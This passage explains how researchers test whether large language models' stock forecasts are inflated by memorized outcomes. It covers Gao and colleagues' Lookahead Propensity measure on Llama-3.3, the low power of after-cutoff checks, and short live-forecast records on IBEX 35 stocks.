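$$\hat\mu_t=\mu(X_t)+L_t\,\varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Here $\mu(X_t)$ is what the model could infer from the information $X_t$ available at the time, $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted, and $L_t$ measures how strongly the model has memorized it. If memorization plays a role, forecasts should be more accurate when the model has memorized the material better.

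The test has three steps:

1. Measure how familiar the model is with each prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment in a text. Gao and colleagues take the 20% with the lowest probabilities and average them. Rare words get higher probabilities when the model has seen the text before. They call the result Lookahead Propensity (LAP).
2. Ask the model whether a headline is good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the stock.
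3. Regress the next day's return on the answer, on LAP and on the two multiplied together. A positive coefficient on the product means that the answers predict returns better for familiar headlines, which indicates look-ahead bias.

The study used Llama-3.3, an open model from Meta, because OpenAI doesn't publish the probabilities of words in a prompt. The first sample had 91,361 headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023. A one-standard-deviation increase in LAP strengthened the link between the model's answers and returns by about 37% of its average size. The second sample had 74,338 company-quarters from 2006 to 2020 and used earnings calls as prompts and later investment spending as the outcome. In that sample, the same increase in LAP strengthened the link by about 19% of its average size.

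In an earlier benchmark, the familiarity measure ranked a text from the training data above one from outside it only 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Familiar headlines may also be about events with clearer consequences. Gao and colleagues address this by controlling for the model's confidence, and the result hardly changes.

A revised version of the test measures memory of the outcome more directly. The model receives only a company and a date and must say whether the stock went up or down, or answer "unknown". LAP is the combined probability of "up" and "down". With this measure, the increases were about 32% for headlines and 12% for earnings calls.

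In the revised study, Llama-3.3's answers about news headlines also predicted returns in 2024, after its training data end, which is good evidence that the model's reading of news has some real value. He (2026), in *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, says the open question is how much of the apparent predictability is due to contamination. Neither version of the study reports directional accuracy, so the percentages don't convert directly into points of hit rate.

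### The short period after the cutoff

Testing a model only on days after its training data end prevents it from relying on memorized outcomes, but leaves little data. Gao and colleagues had to run their first after-release check on an older model, Llama-2, because too few months had passed since Llama-3.3 came out in December 2024. Llama-2 gave them a test period from September 2023 to December 2024. Familiarity no longer improved the forecasts in that period, as expected if memory had caused the earlier improvement.

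Six months after its cutoff, a model has about 125 trading days of clean data, and its hit rate over those days must reach 58.4% to be significant. After two years the threshold is lower, but by then newer models have usually replaced it.

Some researchers instead report accuracy over a long period before the cutoff and use a short period after it as a check. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that this check has little power. If memory adds five percentage points to a model's accuracy before the cutoff and nothing after it, a one-sided 5% test on 60 later days detects the drop only about 19% of the time, and a test on 250 days about 47%. The lack of a significant drop is therefore weak evidence that memory did not raise the model's earlier accuracy.

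Recording forecasts before the outcomes exist removes look-ahead bias. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity each month to score the 35 stocks in Spain's IBEX 35 index. They counted a forecast as correct if it correctly predicted whether the stock would beat the index. The test covered only ten monthly periods, from April 2025 to January 2026, and the developers updated their models during that time.

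Selection can also easily inflate such a short record. Four models with three kinds of prompt make twelve combinations. If none of the twelve had any skill and their results were independent, there would be a 49% chance that at least one beat the index in eight or more of the ten months.

Models trained only on text up to a chosen date, like those in *DatedGPT*, allow much longer tests because their training data contains nothing from later years. They are expensive to build, and so far they are small. ChronoGPT, one of the first, has 1.5 billion parameters, while the Llama-3.3 model in the detection study has 70 billion, so a long test of one of these small models is weak evidence of what a larger model could do.
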